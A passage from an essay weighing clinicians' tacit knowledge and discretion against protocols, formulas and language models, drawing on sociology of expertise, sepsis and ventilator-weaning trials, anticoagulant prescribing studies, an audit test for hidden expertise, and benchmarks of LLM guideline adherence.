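Collins and Thorne (2026) make a broader version of this objection in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Harry Collins is a sociologist who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, and Simon Thorne is a computer scientist. They grant that neural networks come much closer than earlier artificial intelligence to being embedded in human society, but object that language models learn mostly from written text, while experts work out much of what they think in conversation, especially when the knowledge is new.

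Collins and Thorne's main example is a paper that attacked the standard design of gravitational-wave detectors. Collins sent it to a small group of physicists. One said it was professionally done, but the group still recognised it as fringe work and chose not to pursue it. Their reasons included that they had never heard of the author or the journal, that the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and that hostility to relativity was out of date. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists pick up almost all of these criteria by talking within small groups that language models can't join.

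They concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text alone, since fringe journals leave fewer traces in the literature. But physicists wouldn't want a statistical measure of prominence to replace their judgement, because it would also screen out radical new ideas. Doctors face a similar problem when they decide how seriously to take a new trial or guideline. They may rely partly on a colleague's remark after a meeting, and the mindlines that English GPs shared over coffee arose in much the same way.

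Collins and Thorne are less convincing when they explain why models improve. In 2023, ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between three doors. About a year later, language models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute this to new written discussion of the puzzle or to corrections by developers, and deny that the models had become better at reasoning. They then invented another version, on which models and people gave very different answers, and predicted that models would soon catch up on that one too. This makes their explanation hard to test, because they can attribute any later success to new text. A fair test would need problems that nobody had discussed in writing.

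There is some direct evidence that clinicians' notes leave out part of their reasoning. Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, surveyed 39 physicians and interviewed four. The physicians averaged 3.21 on a five-point index combining how much of their reasoning they consciously put into words and how much they recorded. They commented that they usually record their conclusions more than how they reached them. In one interview, a senior lung specialist described becoming worried about patients because of a combination of signs, such as appearance and breathing effort, before being able to explain why. The survey is small and relies on self-report, and several of its authors list an affiliation with the company Aurevia MD.

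But a record can contain evidence of reasoning that nobody wrote down. A worried nurse may check a patient's blood pressure every ten minutes, and a worried doctor may repeat the lactate test early. The record includes the times of those checks and the order for the test. A model trained on such records could learn from what clinicians did, as Goldberg's formulas did, without their explanations. Textbooks and journal articles contain far less of this evidence.

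### Which tacit knowledge a model can learn

Collins's earlier book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, and this division helps to settle how far each side is right. The clinical examples below are invented.

| Kind | Why it is tacit | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | People could say it, but haven't | The dialysis nurses know that a patient's blood pressure stays low for hours after each session, and it doesn't occur to them to tell the emergency doctor |
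| Somatic | The body can do it, but the person can't describe how | A doctor feels from the resistance that a needle has entered a vein |
| Collective | It belongs to a community's practice, and people learn it by taking part | A doctor senses whether colleagues would consider a smaller dose of fluid sensible or negligent |

Collins says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. He thinks people can in principle make the first two explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee".

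Collins and Thorne are right about relational knowledge at any given moment, but the advantage it gives clinicians may not last. They describe early builders of a type of laser who worked from circuit diagrams and put a heavy capacitor on the bench, which seemed the natural place for it. The laser didn't work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the top electrode, which kept the connecting lead short. It became widely understood only later that the lead's length mattered, and the explanation was then written down. Something similar happened with the neonatal nurses' cues. Once such knowledge is in print, a model can learn it, although practitioners will meanwhile have developed new habits that nobody has described. For the dialysis patient, somebody also has to get the fact about her blood pressure tonight. A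 phone call to the dialysis unit would be enough, and a model could recommend one.

A model that only produces text lacks the physical skill of placing a needle, but it may not need that skill to give advice if the person placing the needle types in what they felt. A typed description leaves out more when the perception is too subtle to put into a few words, though images or sensors might supply some of the missing information.

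Language models have done better with collective knowledge than Collins's division would suggest. Fluent language depends heavily on shared social conventions, including how to soften bad news or when a question would be rude, and models have learned many of these from text. Collins and Thorne regard this as statistical imitation of what people wrote, and they decline to say whether models understand any of it. A patient may not care about the difference if the imitation is good enough. Imitation is less likely to be good enough for the unwritten expectations of one particular ward, or for a norm that changed last month. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, also worries that models state fabrications as fluently as facts, which he attributes to their not having grown up in human society.

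A model that acquired a community's collective knowledge would also acquire its mistakes, such as the Tanzanian clinicians' beliefs about malaria.

### When intuition deserves trust

Knowing that a judgement is tacit tells us nothing about whether it is correct. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition worked well. They expected to disagree, but agreed that skilled intuition needs two conditions:

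- The environment must be regular enough. There must be stable relationships between cues that someone could identify and what happens next, or between those cues and the results of possible actions.
- The person must have had a proper chance to learn these relationships, through prolonged practice with feedback that is rapid and unequivocal.

The first condition doesn't require certainty. Poker meets it, because good players improve their odds even though they lose some hands. Confidence can't replace either condition, since a correct intuition and a mistaken one can feel the same.

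Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a fairly regular environment. But they cite a 1992 review by Shanteau that found nurses and physicians performing well at some tasks and poorly at others, so the conditions have to be checked task by task. Anaesthesia often meets both conditions, because a drug can change the blood pressure within minutes while the anaesthetist is watching. Detecting infection in newborns does too, as long as the nurses see the blood results. Giving fluid for sepsis only partly meets them. A doctor who gives 250 ml can soon see its effect on blood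 pressure and get better at predicting it. But whether the total volume helped the patient's kidneys becomes clear only days later, after many other treatments.

Telephone triage nurses often lack feedback, since they may never find out what happened to a caller. With malaria, feedback can be misleading. A patient whose fever would have passed anyway gets better after malaria treatment, which seems to confirm the diagnosis.

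Formulas have an advantage when the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professional judgement with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method was better in 63 studies, the professionals were better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein think statistical methods did better because they are better at finding weak patterns and applying them consistently, not because clinicians are inept. They see no clear example in these studies of clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula had used.

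A language model's training meets the two conditions well for predicting text, because the feedback is immediate and unambiguous and there is a huge amount of practice. Exam questions also give clear feedback, but only on cases that somebody has already settled. Human raters can tell developers whether an answer looks right, but usually not what happened to a patient who was treated that way. Kaul and Khurshid found that no large model's disclosed training data included treatment outcomes, which suggests that the second condition is mostly unmet for choosing treatments.

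The first condition, a regular environment, may also be weaker for a model. If warm hands are a useful sign but the notes rarely mention them, the notes are a less regular environment than the bedside. Records can also preserve misleading feedback. A model trained on the typhoid physician's notes would probably have learned that his predictions were excellent.

Models have access to published trials, which are better evidence than most personal experience because they compare what happened to similar patients under different treatments. A doctor can't observe that in any single patient. Where good trials exist, a model's lack of practice matters less. But no such trial exists for the dialysis patient's first litre of fluid, and her doctor gets little useful feedback either.

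## When departing from a protocol helps patients

Researchers have studied whether departing from protocols helps patients by comparing clinicians with formulas, and care by protocol with care at the doctor's discretion. Their results indicate what a language model would have to match.

### Formulas and the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether people predict better by thinking a case over or by putting the facts into a formula. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* defines the clinical method as one that relies on informal thought and sometimes discussion with colleagues, and the mechanical method as one that applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation. A sepsis protocol that calculates fluid volume from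 body weight is mechanical in this sense.

Meehl mostly sided with the formulas, but he also gave the best-known example against them. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula, which leaves out broken legs because hardly anyone in the data behind it had one.

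The broken-leg example is convincing because the injury is easy to verify and almost certain to keep the professor at home. Most clinical reasons for departing from a protocol are weaker. The invented dialysis patient definitely has heart failure, but it is uncertain how much that should change her fluid. Clinicians could also disagree about whether she looks better than expected from her measurements, and about what follows if she does.

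A clinician needs a strong reason to override a formula that is usually right. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right for 80 patients in 100. Overriding it reverses the prediction, which either corrects a mistake or creates one. Overriding therefore reduces errors only if the formula is wrong for more than half of the patients the clinician picks out, even though it is wrong for only a fifth of patients overall. A decisive fact that the formula doesn't take into account easily meets that standard, but vague unease may not.

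Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of predictions about human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Mechanical methods were on average about 10% more accurate than clinical judgement, and they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. If clinicians often spotted real exceptions to the formula and overrode it only for those, they should have beaten it in more than the 8 of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite from this research.

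These studies compare ways of combining information about a person, but someone has to collect that information before a formula can use it. A nurse who notices the dialysis patient's warm hands contributes information, even if a formula would make better use of it. The studies also concern predictions, and a doctor who correctly predicts that a patient will get worse may still choose the wrong treatment.

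### What a protocol replaces

Trials can directly compare treatment by protocol with treatment at the doctor's discretion. The best-known sepsis protocol was early goal-directed therapy, in which staff spent six hours adjusting fluids, vasopressors, drugs that strengthen the heartbeat and blood transfusions to reach set targets for the circulation. A single-hospital trial published in 2001 found markedly lower mortality with it than with usual care. ProCESS, a larger trial, tested whether that result held elsewhere. *A randomized trial of protocol-based care for early septic shock* (2014) describes how 31 American emergency departments randomly assigned patients with septic shock to one of three groups for the first six hours. Wiki Journal Club gives the total as 1,341 patients.

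| Group | How staff decided on treatment | Deaths in hospital by day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Early goal-directed therapy | Protocol based on the 2001 trial | 21.0% |
| Protocol-based standard therapy | New protocol using less invasive monitoring | 18.2% |
| Usual care | The doctors' own discretion | 18.9% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Patients in the two protocol groups combined had 1.04 times the risk of death of those in usual care (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.31). Mortality at 90 days and at one year did not differ significantly either. So discretion did about as well as the protocols, although the interval is too wide to rule out a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm from the protocols.

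The earlier protocol may still have worked when it was introduced. ProCESS took place in academic hospitals (NIH, 2014), and their doctors had had more than a decade to learn from the 2001 result. If they had already adopted the useful parts, such as recognising sepsis early and treating it promptly, a protocol had less to add. The trial can't confirm this explanation, but studies of mechanical ventilators support the same idea and describe the wards in more detail.

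A ventilator breathes for patients who can't breathe well enough themselves. Staying on one too long raises the risk of lung infection and other complications, so staff have to notice when a patient is ready to be weaned off it. *Effect on the duration of mechanical ventilation of identifying patients* (1996) reports a randomised trial of 300 adults in which staff screened everyone's breathing daily. In the intervention group, patients who passed the screening tried breathing on their own for up to two hours, and staff told the doctor when a patient succeeded. Doctors made all the decisions in both groups.

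Patients in the intervention group were more severely ill, but they spent a median of 4.5 days on the ventilator, compared with 6 days in the control group. They typically came off within one day of meeting the screening criteria, instead of three. Complications, including reinsertion of the breathing tube, occurred in 20% of the intervention group and 41% of the control group. Some doctors in the control group may have had good reasons to wait, but most of the extra delay seems to have been unnecessary. The remedy was simple, and Rubenfeld remarked in *Weaning Physicians from Weaning* that the investigators "did it with a telephone call."

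Krishnan, Moore and colleagues (2004) tried a similar protocol in a 14-bed intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins and found no benefit (*A Prospective, Controlled Trial of a Protocol-based Strategy to Discontinue Mechanical Ventilation*). About 75% of patients in both groups came off the ventilator successfully, after a median of 60.4 hours with the protocol and 68.0 hours without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Hospital mortality was also not significantly different, at 36.4% with the protocol and 33.1% without it.

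The unit had unusually many doctors. Krishnan and colleagues calculated that it had about 9.5 physician-hours per bed per day, compared with 3.5, 4.0 and 4.7 in three earlier trials of weaning protocols. The doctors also held bedside rounds for about three hours every day, using a printed form that covered each body system. They were therefore likely to notice without a protocol that a patient was ready to come off the ventilator. The protocol also caused a small delay, since patients who had passed the breathing test often waited because nurses were reluctant to interrupt morning rounds to ask for the order to remove the tube.

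Krishnan and colleagues call their staffing explanation speculative. They assigned patients by odd or even hospital number rather than at random, and they designed the trial to detect a difference of a day, so they could have missed a benefit of several hours. Doctors could also take patients in the protocol group off the ventilator on their own judgement, which made the two groups' care more alike.

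Cochrane's *The usefulness of weaning protocols* covered 17 trials with 2,434 patients and found that protocols shortened ventilation by 26% on average, but not in neurosurgical units. Patients with a brain injury may breathe well but still be unable to keep their airway clear, which might be why a breathing test helps less there. Results varied a lot between trials, and the reviewers couldn't test whether staffing or organisation explained the variation because some trials hadn't considered those factors.

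*Nurse-led weaning protocols* found shorter ventilation in four of five studies. In the fifth, the obstacle was how staff used the protocol. Nurses lacked confidence in it, and many patients met its criteria at night, when there were fewer staff, so doctors often waited until morning to remove the tube. Waiting may have been sensible for any one patient, since fewer people were there to help if something went wrong. But a patient's test results would not show this reason for waiting, because it depended on night staffing.

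The same protocol can help on one ward and harm on another, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the protocol's instruction is right for 90 patients in 100, so staff who always follow it treat 90 correctly. On a well-staffed ward without the protocol, clinicians spot 8 of the 10 exceptions but overlook the standard treatment for 5 of the other 90 patients, so they treat 93 correctly. On a stretched ward without the protocol, clinicians also spot 8 exceptions but overlook the standard treatment for 25 patients, so they treat 73 correctly. Always following the protocol would therefore result in 3 fewer correct decisions on the first ward and 17 more on the second.

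In principle, a ward could use the protocol as a reminder and let clinicians handle the exceptions, which would work better than relying on either alone. If that prevented every oversight and the clinicians still spotted 8 exceptions, they would treat 98 patients correctly. Under the Johns Hopkins protocol, for example, a doctor could forbid the daily screening for a particular patient. But clinicians may look less carefully for exceptions once they have a protocol to rely on.

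Some ventilators now wean patients automatically, adjusting their support in response to the patient's breathing. *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2025) combined 62 trials of such systems, with 5,052 participants in total. Compared with usual care or a protocol carried out by staff, the systems probably shorten ventilation by 24% and reduce the need to put the breathing tube back in, with little or no effect on deaths. Although these systems aren't language models, their success shows that software can take over a clinical adjustment when the machine measures most of what matters and gets rapid feedback. In the dialysis patient's fluid decision, much less of what matters is measured and feedback is much slower.

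### Did doctors depart for the right patients?

Weaning protocols mostly prevent oversights. It is harder to judge doctors who knowingly depart from a guideline. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied this in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulants (blood thinners) prevent many of these strokes but can cause life-threatening bleeding.

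American guidelines from 2006 and 2008 used a score called CHADS2. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. The guidelines recommended an anticoagulant for patients with 2 points or more and allowed aspirin for those with fewer. The score predicts strokes but doesn't account for the risk of bleeding.

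Abaluck and colleagues examined the records of about 113,000 newly diagnosed patients and 5,800 doctors in the US veterans' health service from 2002 to 2013. To distinguish doctors who didn't know the guideline from those who knowingly departed from it, they found the first time each doctor mentioned CHADS2 in any patient's notes and counted the doctor as aware from then on. This measure is imperfect because a doctor may know the score for years without writing it down. But prescribing did change at the first mention. The share of low-scoring patients who got an anticoagulant fell by nearly 5 percentage points, while the share of higher-scoring patients who got one rose by less than 2.

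After that, doctors still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases, so lack of awareness explains only a small part of the gap. Patients' refusals probably don't explain much of it either. Abaluck and colleagues cite one study in which 93% of patients offered warfarin, the usual anticoagulant at the time, accepted it.

To judge the informed departures, the researchers had to estimate how much each patient would have gained from the drug. Records don't show this directly, so they used eight older trials that had randomly assigned patients to receive an anticoagulant or not. A machine-learning program searched the trial data for patient characteristics associated with a larger or smaller reduction in strokes. The researchers checked its predictions by training it on seven trials and testing it on the eighth. It predicted real differences but overestimated them about twofold, so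 they scaled its predictions down before applying them to the veterans.

The drug's estimated benefit went from about 3 fewer strokes a year per 100 patients near the bottom of the range to 6 near the top. The program found no reliable pattern in who would bleed because of the drug, so the researchers assumed that the drug caused 1.8 extra bleeds a year per 100 patients in every group.

On that assumption, the doctors chose whom to treat about as well as a random draw would have. Making every doctor aware of CHADS2 would prevent only 1% more strokes for each bleed caused. Giving the same number of prescriptions strictly to the patients with the highest scores would prevent 14% more, and strict use of a guideline built from the machine-learning estimates would prevent 22% more. Abaluck and colleagues, whose working paper was first titled *Mastering the Art of Cookbook Medicine* (2020), concluded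 that most departures were not justified by who would benefit.

The doctors might have had information that the trials had not recorded, so the researchers added details from the veterans' records on frailty, falls, liver disease, alcohol abuse and earlier bleeds. These details explained little of the doctors' choices. However, the check covered only what someone had recorded, and the analysis still relied on the assumption about bleeding.

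Just over two years later, the same five researchers dropped that assumption and reached a very different conclusion. Their slides, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (2025), show that the veterans' average risk of bleeding without treatment was 5.0%, compared with 2.7% in the trials. Patients who stood to gain most from stroke prevention also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding. The trials provided too little information to establish whether the drug causes more bleeds in people who already bleed easily.

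The two invented patients in the table show why this matters. "Equal harm" means that the drug causes 1.8 extra bleeds per 100 patients, whatever their existing risk. "Proportional harm" means that it raises each patient's existing risk by 36%, which is also 1.8 extra bleeds per 100 for patients with the average risk of 5%.

| Per 100 patients like this one | Frail patient | Fitter patient |
|---|---|---|
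| Strokes the drug prevents | 6 | 3 |
| Bleeds without the drug | 10 | 2.5 |
| Extra bleeds, equal harm | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Extra bleeds, proportional harm | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Strokes prevented per extra bleed, equal harm | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Strokes prevented per extra bleed, proportional harm | 1.7 | 3.3 |

A doctor who withholds the drug from the frail patient and gives it to the fitter one is right if the harm is proportional, but wrong if the harm is equal, because the frail patient is then the better candidate.

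Doctors seemed to weigh bleeding against strokes, which CHADS2 doesn't do. In Abaluck and colleagues' simulations based on the doctors' choices, more than 90% of doctors did better than CHADS2 if harm was proportional to benefit, and none did if the two were unrelated. Following the score strictly could do worse than treating patients at random. These results come from slides rather than a full paper, and it's still unknown which assumption is closer to the truth. But they undermine the earlier conclusion that most departures were mistakes.

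Taking the bleeding risk into account doesn't show that a doctor weighed it well, because doctors can exaggerate a real danger. The 2022 paper cites research in which doctors estimated the rate of brain haemorrhage caused by warfarin at more than ten times the figure from studies. It also cites evidence that doctors prescribe differently after one of their own patients has bled.

Pooling doctors' decisions may cancel out some of these individual errors. *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, the abstract of a talk by Chan on the later work, reports that ranking patients by how likely doctors in general were to treat them performs better than strictly following the known guidelines. A model trained on many doctors' prescriptions might learn something like this ranking, much as Goldberg's formulas reproduced clinicians' judgements without their inconsistency. Such a model would not remove an error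 that most doctors share, such as an exaggerated fear of bleeding.

### Testing whether doctors know more than the record

The anticoagulant study had to guess at what doctors knew beyond the data. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that can detect such knowledge without identifying it. It uses three quantities for each patient:

- X is the recorded data available to an algorithm.
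- H is the clinician's decision.
- Y is what happened to the patient.

Suppose two patients have identical records, and the doctor admits one and sends the other home. If the doctor had only the record to go on, the choice was arbitrary, and the admitted patient should be no more likely than the other to turn out to need the hospital. In statistical terms, the outcome Y is independent of the doctor's decision H given the record X, written Y ⊥ H | X. If the admitted patients in such pairs turn out to need the hospital more often, the doctors must have used information that wasn't in the record.

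Alur and colleagues test whether the doctors' success was luck by shuffling their decisions. They pair patients whose records match as closely as possible and count how many decisions turned out wrong. For each pair, a computer then swaps the two decisions with a 50% chance. They count the wrong decisions again, and repeat the swapping and counting 1,000 times. If the shuffled decisions almost never do as well as the real ones, the doctors' success was probably not luck.

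They tried this on 3,617 patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract at three American emergency departments. X was the nine items used to calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk for such patients. These items include pulse, blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient had fainted. H was the emergency doctor's decision to admit or discharge. Y was whether the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42% of patients had at least one of these outcomes.

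Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine items, there were only 44 in which swapping the doctors' two decisions could change the number of errors. In these pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. The doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have the bad outcome in 42 pairs and discharged that patient in the other 2. Arbitrary choices would have produced a split close to 22 and 22, and the probability of doing this well by luck was below 1 in 1,000.

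Alur and colleagues suggest that the doctors might have known which patients were taking blood thinners. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them. A doctor can ask the patient about them.

### Extra knowledge and worse decisions

The doctors in the bleeding study had useful information that the score lacked, but simple rules based on the score made fewer errors overall. The table converts the rates that Alur and colleagues report into approximate numbers per 1,000 patients. "Needed the hospital" means the patient had one of the bad outcomes.

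| Who gets admitted | Admitted | Sent home but needed the hospital | Admitted without needing it | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 860 | 4 | 440 | 55% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 800 | 8 | 390 | 60% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 730 | 13 | 330 | 66% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 400 | 113 | 90 | 79% |

The last rule has the most correct decisions, but no hospital would want to send home 113 people who needed treatment. The percentage of correct decisions treats a missed bleed and an unnecessary night in hospital as equally bad. It is fairer to compare the doctors with the second rule, since guidelines say patients scoring 0 or 1 can safely go home. The doctors sent home about 4 fewer patients who needed the hospital than that rule would have, and admitted about 50 more who didn't. People would disagree about whether that exchange is acceptable,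 and a more accurate score can't resolve the disagreement.

Doctors can know more than an algorithm and still decide worse, because a decision also depends on how well they use the information available to both. Alur and colleagues show this with a small model in which the outcome is X + U plus some noise, where X is available to both the expert and the algorithm but only the expert can see U. The expert perceives only whether X and U are positive or negative, and predicts the outcome by adding 1 for each positive value and subtracting 1 for each negative one. If X is 8 and U is 1, the outcome without noise is 9. An algorithm that uses only X predicts 8, while the expert predicts 2, which is much further off despite the expert's knowledge of U. The best prediction would use the algorithm's X and the expert's U, but whether clinicians and software combine their strengths in practice is a separate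 question.

The test also can't establish that a treatment decision was good. In the bleeding study, admission works as a prediction that the patient will need the hospital, and a specialist rather than the emergency doctor usually decided later whether to treat the bleeding. The dialysis patient's fluid is different because the decision itself affects the outcome. If doctors chose between 1,000 and 2,100 ml by tossing a coin, and the larger volume harmed some patients, outcomes would still depend on the doctors' decisions after fixing X. The test would then indicate hidden knowledge even though the doctors had used none. Alur and colleagues name this as an important limitation of their approach.

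*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to decisions that are meant to change the outcome, using a study of college advisers and their students. There too, a link between the adviser's action and the student's later results is necessary but not sufficient to show that the adviser expertly chose the action for that student.

The bleeding study's biggest limitation for assessing language models is that X contained only nine items. The doctors' extra information might have come from the patient's face or something the patient said, and so been missing from the record entirely. It might equally have come from a medication list, which the score doesn't include but a model could read. So the study shows that doctors had information beyond the score's inputs, but not that they had information beyond what a model could find in the whole record.

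Repeating the test with the whole record would be difficult, because many patients share the same nine values but hardly any have the same notes. Alur and colleagues mention that researchers could avoid matching pairs by training an algorithm to predict outcomes from the record, then checking whether adding the doctor's decision improves the predictions for new patients. If it does, the doctor might have known something that wasn't in the record, or the algorithm might have missed useful information in the record.

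## Applying guidance and choosing treatment in written cases

The doctors in the bleeding study knew something that the risk score left out, but a model might have found the same information elsewhere in the record. A written case, or vignette, avoids that uncertainty because everyone tested gets the same description of the patient. They still have to decide which guidance applies and what to do, so written cases test one part of situational judgement separately from the skill of gathering facts.

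### Recognising a recommendation and applying it

The largest of these tests, *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), covers 32,155 recommendations. They come from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025 in nine countries and regions and by two international organisations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, extracted the recommendations, and DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a conversation around each one, in which an invented clinician applies the recommendation while talking to an invented patient.

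The researchers used each conversation for two tasks:

- For detection, they gave the tested model the whole conversation and asked it to list any clinical recommendations in it, with the titles of the guidelines they came from.
- For adherence, they cut the conversation just before the clinician applied the recommendation, and the tested model wrote the next reply. They gave it no further instructions. GPT-4o then judged whether the reply contained the recommendation.

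In tests of eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025, detection rates ranged from 71.1% to 89.6%, and adherence rates from 21.8% to 63.2%. The models could rarely name the right guideline. GPT-5 was the best at this, naming it for 29.7% of recommendations.

Tan and colleagues also classed 6,632 recommendations as safety-critical, meaning that an omission, delay or mistake could reasonably lead to severe harm, permanent disability or death within hours to days. The table shows four of the eight models.

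| Model | Detected, all | Applied, all | Detected, safety-critical | Applied, safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 63.2% | 86.9% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 50.0% | 93.6% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 41.8% | 89.6% | 39.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 79.4% | 21.8% | 82.6% | 16.7% |

For GPT-5, the gap between detecting and applying recommendations grew from 16 to 26 percentage points on the safety-critical ones. Most of that growth came from better detection, as it did for five other models. But adherence fell by 1 to 5 points for all eight models, when one would hope for it to rise.

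Tan and colleagues go a bit too far in interpreting the gap as one between knowing a guideline and acting on it. The conversation in the detection task contains the recommendation, so a careful reader could pick it out without having known it beforehand. Detection therefore partly tests reading. The adherence task is also strict, because the model gets only one reply, which scores zero unless it includes the target recommendation. If the target were 30 ml/kg of fluid for the invented dialysis patient, a reply that only asked when she last had dialysis would fail.

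Clinicians in China reviewed 1,500 of the conversations. They nearly always agreed that the shortened version was a reasonable lead-in to the recommendation, though that doesn't rule out other acceptable replies. They gave full marks for clinical soundness to only 44.3% of the complete conversations. Their complaints included missing alternatives and incomplete questioning of the patient.

The exact size of the gap therefore means little, but it probably reflects a real difficulty. Models do much better when the question points them to the recommendation. Tunçekin and Aktaş (2026), in *Performance of large language models in urological decision support*, put 105 separate questions about urinary stones to four models in mid-2025 and had two urologists score the answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the European guideline. Average scores ranged from 1.81 to 1.87. The urologists agreed only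 fairly well before they discussed their differences, but scores this high suggest that the models could usually supply the content when asked. In Tan and colleagues' conversations, the model has to work out from the patient's remarks that a recommendation is relevant, as a clinician does.

### Colorectal cancer and Kenyan primary care

Newer models also have trouble turning what they recognise into the right action. *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in September 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, on cases of bowel cancer that had spread to the lining of the abdomen. Treatment may combine drugs, surgery to remove the tumours, and chemotherapy given directly into the abdomen, and the order of these treatments matters a great deal.

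The researchers wrote 36 main cases from a 2026 consensus guideline and gave each one to ten models three times. The models had to choose the next action and, where relevant, state whether surgery and abdominal chemotherapy were appropriate and whether the patient was at high risk. An answer counted as fully concordant if every scored part matched an accepted answer. Individual models were fully concordant in 49.1% to 63.0% of their answers, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Overall, 56.4% of answers were fully concordant and 32.8% contradicted the reference on at least one point. Without the ten cases the researchers had used to develop the prompt, overall full concordance drops to 50.4%.

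For patients whose cancer had come back after an earlier operation, the models had to classify the risk as well as choose a treatment. GLM-5.3-Flash classified the risk correctly in 88.9% of its answers, but gave high-risk patients an acceptable next treatment in only 12.5%. No model scored above 50% on treatment. These results are better evidence of a gap between recognising and acting than the detection scores, because the model had to produce the risk label itself, but they rest on only eight or nine cases. The researchers also wrote six pairs of cases that differed in one decisive fact, such as the patient's fitness. No model reliably changed its advice in the right direction for more than three pairs.

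These models might do better with more step-by-step reasoning, which Qi and colleagues switched off where they could and otherwise set to the lowest level available. An answer that differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong, because the guideline relies heavily on experts' agreement. Several randomised trials have failed to show a benefit from parts of this treatment. Only 21 of the 1,080 answers (1.9%) met the researchers' definitions of a clinically consequential error, and those came from five cases.

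It's also unclear what score a surgeon would get. Two colorectal surgeons reviewed the proposed reference answers and mostly agreed with them, but didn't take the test themselves. Tan and colleagues don't report a score for clinicians either.

In a study in Kenya, language models scored well above clinicians. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, used thousands of cases that 145 Kenyan nurses wrote about the problems they meet in local clinics. Doctors wrote answers by hand, as if advising the nurse, and usually took 10 to 15 minutes per case. Five models available in mid-2025 answered the same cases. Six experienced family physicians then rated the answers for a sample of 507 cases on a five-point scale, without being told who or what had written each one.

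For alignment with guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. The doctors scored lowest on including critical information, at 2.58, compared with 4.16 to 4.68 for the models. Raters also judged that the models' advice would do less harm if a nurse followed it. The doctors, who were local, also scored lower on taking account of local culture and resources, averaging 4.33 compared with 4.86 for the best model, OpenAI's o3.

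Just over half of the 51 doctors had less than a year's experience. Mwaniki and colleagues chose them because doctors like these advise nurses in Kenyan public clinics. The comparison is relevant to those clinics, but it doesn't show how the models would compare with the physicians who did the rating. The doctors also wrote their answers by hand at a workshop, which may have made them less complete, and completeness showed one of the widest gaps. The prompt asked the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines, while the doctors never saw the scoring criteria. These differences in set-up probably explain some of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

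The Kenyan results are compatible with the colorectal ones. Raters in Kenya judged the overall quality of each answer, so a model could do well with any sensible plan. In the colorectal test, it had to match particular answers about a specialised disease.

### When the guideline is wrong for the patient

An adherence score counts every departure from a protocol as an error, even a justified one. Suppose a protocol's instruction is right for 90 patients in 100. A model that always follows it scores 100% for adherence and treats 90 patients correctly. A second model departs from it for 8 of the 10 exceptions, so it scores 92% but treats 98 patients correctly. A third departs from it for 8 patients who needed the standard treatment, so it also scores 92% but treats only 82 correctly. On adherence alone, the first model looks best and the other two look equally good.

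Tan and colleagues avoid part of this problem, because they had each conversation written to fit its recommendation. But their test therefore includes no patients for whom the recommendation is wrong, so a model would not score lower for recommending the standard treatment to everyone.

In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) had 13 oncologists trace the notes of 121 real lung cancer patients through the decision tree of an American guideline, which took over 130 hours. They rejected comparing a model's choice with what the patient's own doctors did, because real treatment decisions also reflect patients' preferences, drug availability, hospital protocols and the physician's experience. Their method is a sensible way to measure whether a model can follow the tree. But the factors they wanted to exclude are a large part of situational judgement, so a model could score perfectly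 without having that judgement.

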